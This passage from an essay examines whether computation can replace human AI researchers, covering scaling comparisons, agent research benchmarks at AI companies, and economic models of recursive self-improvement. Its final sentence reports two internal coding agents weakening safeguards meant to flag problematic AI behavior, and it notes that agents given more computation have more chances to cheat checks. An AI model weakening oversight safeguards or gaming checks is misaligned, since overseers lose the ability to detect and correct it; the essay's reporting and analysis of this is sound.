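Their figures also imply that the modern network's advantage grows by about 63% for each fourfold increase in computation. Going from 1.3 × 10²² to 10²⁷ FLOP takes about eight such increases, which would make the advantage fifty times larger. An LSTM trained with as much computation as GPT-6 Astra would then match a modern network trained with somewhat under 10²² FLOP, far less than GPT-3 used. This estimate is little more than a guess, because it extrapolates ten orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM run in the experiments. It may also overstate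 the LSTM's performance, because an LSTM has to read text one token at a time, which would make it hard to keep thousands of chips busy.

The data would matter too. In 2012, researchers commonly trained and tested language models on the Penn Treebank, which has only about a million words. A huge network could memorize those words without learning much about the world, however fast the computer.

Newer methods have improved results in small tests without a larger network. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy retrained a 1989 network that read handwritten digits. He kept its size but used newer training techniques, and it made 60% fewer errors, though it could still only read digits.

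How far today's methods would have got in 2012 depends on the computer used. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous that year, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train on two graphics cards. GPT-6 Astra took about two billion times as much. Gundlach and colleagues found that newer methods made small models less than 100 times more efficient to train, which would not come close to making up the difference.

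The fastest supercomputer of 2012, Titan in Tennessee, did about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At full speed, it could have done the computation for GPT-3, and therefore for gpt-oss-20b, in about seven months, though in practice the training would have taken longer. By this count, hardware alone did not prevent people in 2012 from building a useful language model. They also lacked the methods, the data and a reason to give one project the whole machine for most of a year.

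Some of the methods that people lacked in 2012 depend on larger computers, though. Developers often train a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger BERT and needed 3% of the computation used to train BERT. Someone who knew this technique in 2012 would still have had no large model for the small one to imitate.

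## Whether computation can replace human AI researchers

The newest argument for computation is that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could do AI research. A developer with enough computers could then use them to find whatever methods are still missing, and reaching AGI would require no further human insight. In 1976 Moravec imagined crude programs improving themselves, but AI companies have only recently been able to measure how much such programs contribute.

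### Research tasks at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028 the company aims to have an automated AI researcher that would still work under human supervision.

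EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's November estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human intervention:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

How often AI agents succeeded without help depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

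OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the figures don't measure changes in the agents' ability alone. Researchers who trust agents more may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to keep for themselves, which would exaggerate it.

The percentages also cover only work that people chose to delegate. In September, high-level planning was still a minimal part of the output of OpenAI's agents, and people set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Agents could therefore complete every task they receive while people still choose the research direction. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that humans are "still central to AI development".

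OpenAI already uses computation to do a great deal of research work. By mid-August, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. At list prices, the median researcher's use of agents rose from a little over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October. This roughly fourfold rise in two months fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

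### Experiments at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has tested its models on research problems with a fixed goal. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

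In a more open-ended experiment, agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was 0% if the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computation. That was roughly ten times the hours the two people worked, so the result does not show that an agent is better per hour. But a developer can buy 800 hours of agents' work in a few days, and this argument relies on that advantage.

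The agents designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic also tried to measure research judgment. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, gave various models the work up to that point, and prompted them to propose the next step. Another model, given the outcome of the session, compared the proposals with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The increase is some evidence that models' judgment is improving, but the test does not show that it is better than researchers' judgment, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

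Google DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve discovered better algorithms that cut the training time of a large language model by 1%, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025).

### Labor and computation for experiments

AI research needs labor, to come up with ideas and write code, and computation, to test the ideas. Whitfill and Wu combine the two in a standard formula from economics:

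F = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here *F* is the effective amount of research, *K* is the computation available for experiments, *L* is the labor of people and AI systems, and γ is the weight given to computation. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 2, for example, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computation leads companies to use 2% more computation per researcher. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *F* = *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ).

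Suppose that *K* and *L* both start at 1 and have equal weight, so F is also 1. AI agents then multiply the labor while the computation for experiments stays the same:

| Increase in labor | F if σ = 2 | F if σ = 1 | F if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100-fold | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000-fold | 2,550 | 100 | 2.00 |

With σ = 2, a hundredfold increase in labor raises F to (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)² = 5.5², or about 30. Labor substitutes well for computation in this case, perhaps because better researchers choose their experiments more carefully. With σ = 0.5, the same increase raises F to only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98, and no amount of labor can raise it above 2 without more computation for experiments. Doubling that computation after the hundredfold increase in labor nearly doubles F.

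### When progress speeds itself up

Better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, who then find still better algorithms. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Whitfill and Wu write the rate at which the quality of algorithms, *A*, improves as

d*A*/d*t* = θ*A*^φ × F^λ,

where θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more research than the last. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling the research less than doubles the speed of progress.

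They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the number of computers stays fixed. The table shows what happens in the long run if φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.8, values chosen only for illustration.

| Substitution | Progress accelerates if | In this example | Growth rate after *A* improves tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.3 | Doubles |
| σ = 1, with a weight of 0.7 for labor | φ + 0.7λ > 1 | 1.06 | Rises by 15% |
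| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5 | Falls by two thirds |

The middle row uses the labor weight of 0.7 from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which models technology in general and bases the weight on labor's share of research spending. AI companies spend a much larger share of their research money on computers. If labor's weight is 0.4 instead, the sum in the middle row is 0.82 and progress slows down.

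Whitfill and Wu consider acceleration implausible if σ is below 1, because it would require φ to be above 1. A constant number of human researchers would then also have produced an explosion without AI.

### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The resulting σ is 2.58, which means labor and computation replace each other easily.

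Their second estimate assumes that researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments, which is research computation divided by the computation needed to train a leading model. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a leading model needs a hundred times as much, each experiment costs ten times more. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labor without extra experiments would achieve nothing.

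Both estimates rest on only 27 yearly observations and some very rough data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computation most of the companies used for research. They took the ratio from a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year.

This especially weakens the second estimate, because if research computation is always a third of training computation, the number of full-sized experiments is always one third, and the data contain no variation in that input. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate has a problem too, because if the size of leading models were irrelevant, adding it to the calculation should have left σ about the same.

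*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests two ways to get better evidence. Companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computation or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. These proposals are modern versions of Hanson's question to Moravec about trading researchers for computers.

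OpenAI has reported that its median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computation, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents, according to EconoTimes. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, a team that loses 30% of its computation loses at most 30% of its research. If 30% is the most these researchers would give up, their answer implies they think agents increase the team's research by at most 43% (1/0.7 = 1.43).

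That is far less than research employees reported in an Anthropic survey from March 2026. The median estimate among the 130 respondents was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The questions were different, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. Still, both answers could be roughly right if people produce several times as much code and analysis but then have to wait for experiments.

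### The dispute over acceleration

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the odds at over 60% that an AI model will train its own successor from start to finish before 2029. Anthropic's main argument is that breakthroughs like the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of making something bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do very well.

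Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both formerly of Epoch AI, argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2025 interview with Patel. They think AI research needs growing amounts of computation for experiments as well as more thinking, so automating the thinking would not be enough to cause one. OpenAI expects that computation may become a more important limit as agents remove others. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any earlier month on record, but the company's computation had also grown a lot.

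*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists possible ways around the bottleneck: more efficient experiments, methods that depend less on computation, ideas that need no experiments, and better extrapolation from small tests. Better extrapolation could matter a great deal, because if researchers can learn as much from a model a thousandth the size of the best ones, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. A single gain of this kind would raise the limit on research without removing it, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Experience so far is mixed, since some of the most valuable methods, including the Transformer, show their full advantage only in large models.

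*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI that can do a growing share of research tasks, rather than all of them, while people do the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, automating half the tasks lets the same researchers accomplish at most 6 times as much, however many AI agents they have. Automating 90% of the tasks raises the limit to about 370 times.

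For progress to accelerate on fixed hardware, AI has to take over tasks fast enough and also become efficient fast enough, because better efficiency lets the same computers run more AI researchers. Tadepalli measures each as a return on research, which has to be above 1. The return is 3.45 for taking over tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency, calculated as the yearly growth in efficiency (0.92 on a logarithmic scale) divided by the growth in research staff (0.86). At 1.07, each doubling of total research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep up the pace. Other published estimates of the efficiency return include 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models.

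When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The figure is also probably too high, because the model includes the computation that runs AI researchers but not the computation for their experiments. The historical estimates have a similar bias because they come from years in which computation grew very fast, so some of the gains they attribute to research may have required larger computers.

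All these models are about whether progress could accelerate on a fixed number of computers, not whether computation can replace people. If AI can do everything a researcher does, computation provides both the labor and the experiments. Doubling the number of computers then doubles both, which doubles the amount of research whatever the value of σ. Even if experiments are a severe bottleneck, research would grow as fast as the supply of computation, with no people involved. A low σ is therefore a strong argument against a sudden explosion, but a much weaker one against the claim that more computation could eventually produce the missing ideas.

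### What people would still have supplied

The argument starts from neural network agents that people have already built using inventions such as the Transformer and reinforcement learning, and trained on human writing. Nobody could have started the loop in 2012 by running that year's language models on a larger computer, because those models could not do research. At most, the argument shows that computation becomes sufficient after human ideas have produced a good enough AI researcher.

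Whether today's agents are close to replacing human AI researchers depends mainly on their judgment, such as in choosing which problems matter and recognizing dead ends. Anthropic thinks models may eventually acquire this judgment, as they have other abilities they once lacked. It also grants that great research judgment might be something that "cannot come from scaling up training inputs like compute and data", in which case further progress would require a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer. The agents would then need that idea before they were good enough to find it. They might still find it by trying many possibilities, as Legg expected researchers with faster computers to do, but only if they could tell when they had succeeded.

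That requires results that a person or program can check. Anthropic's speed test has a quick automatic check, and the supervision experiment had a numerical score. It is much harder to check whether a research program is worth two years of work, or whether a change that helps a small model will help one that costs a billion dollars to train. In the second case, the only sure test may be to train the large model, and without a less demanding test, researchers would quickly run short of computation for experiments.

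The checks also have to be hard to cheat, since more computation gives the agents more chances to find a way. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.
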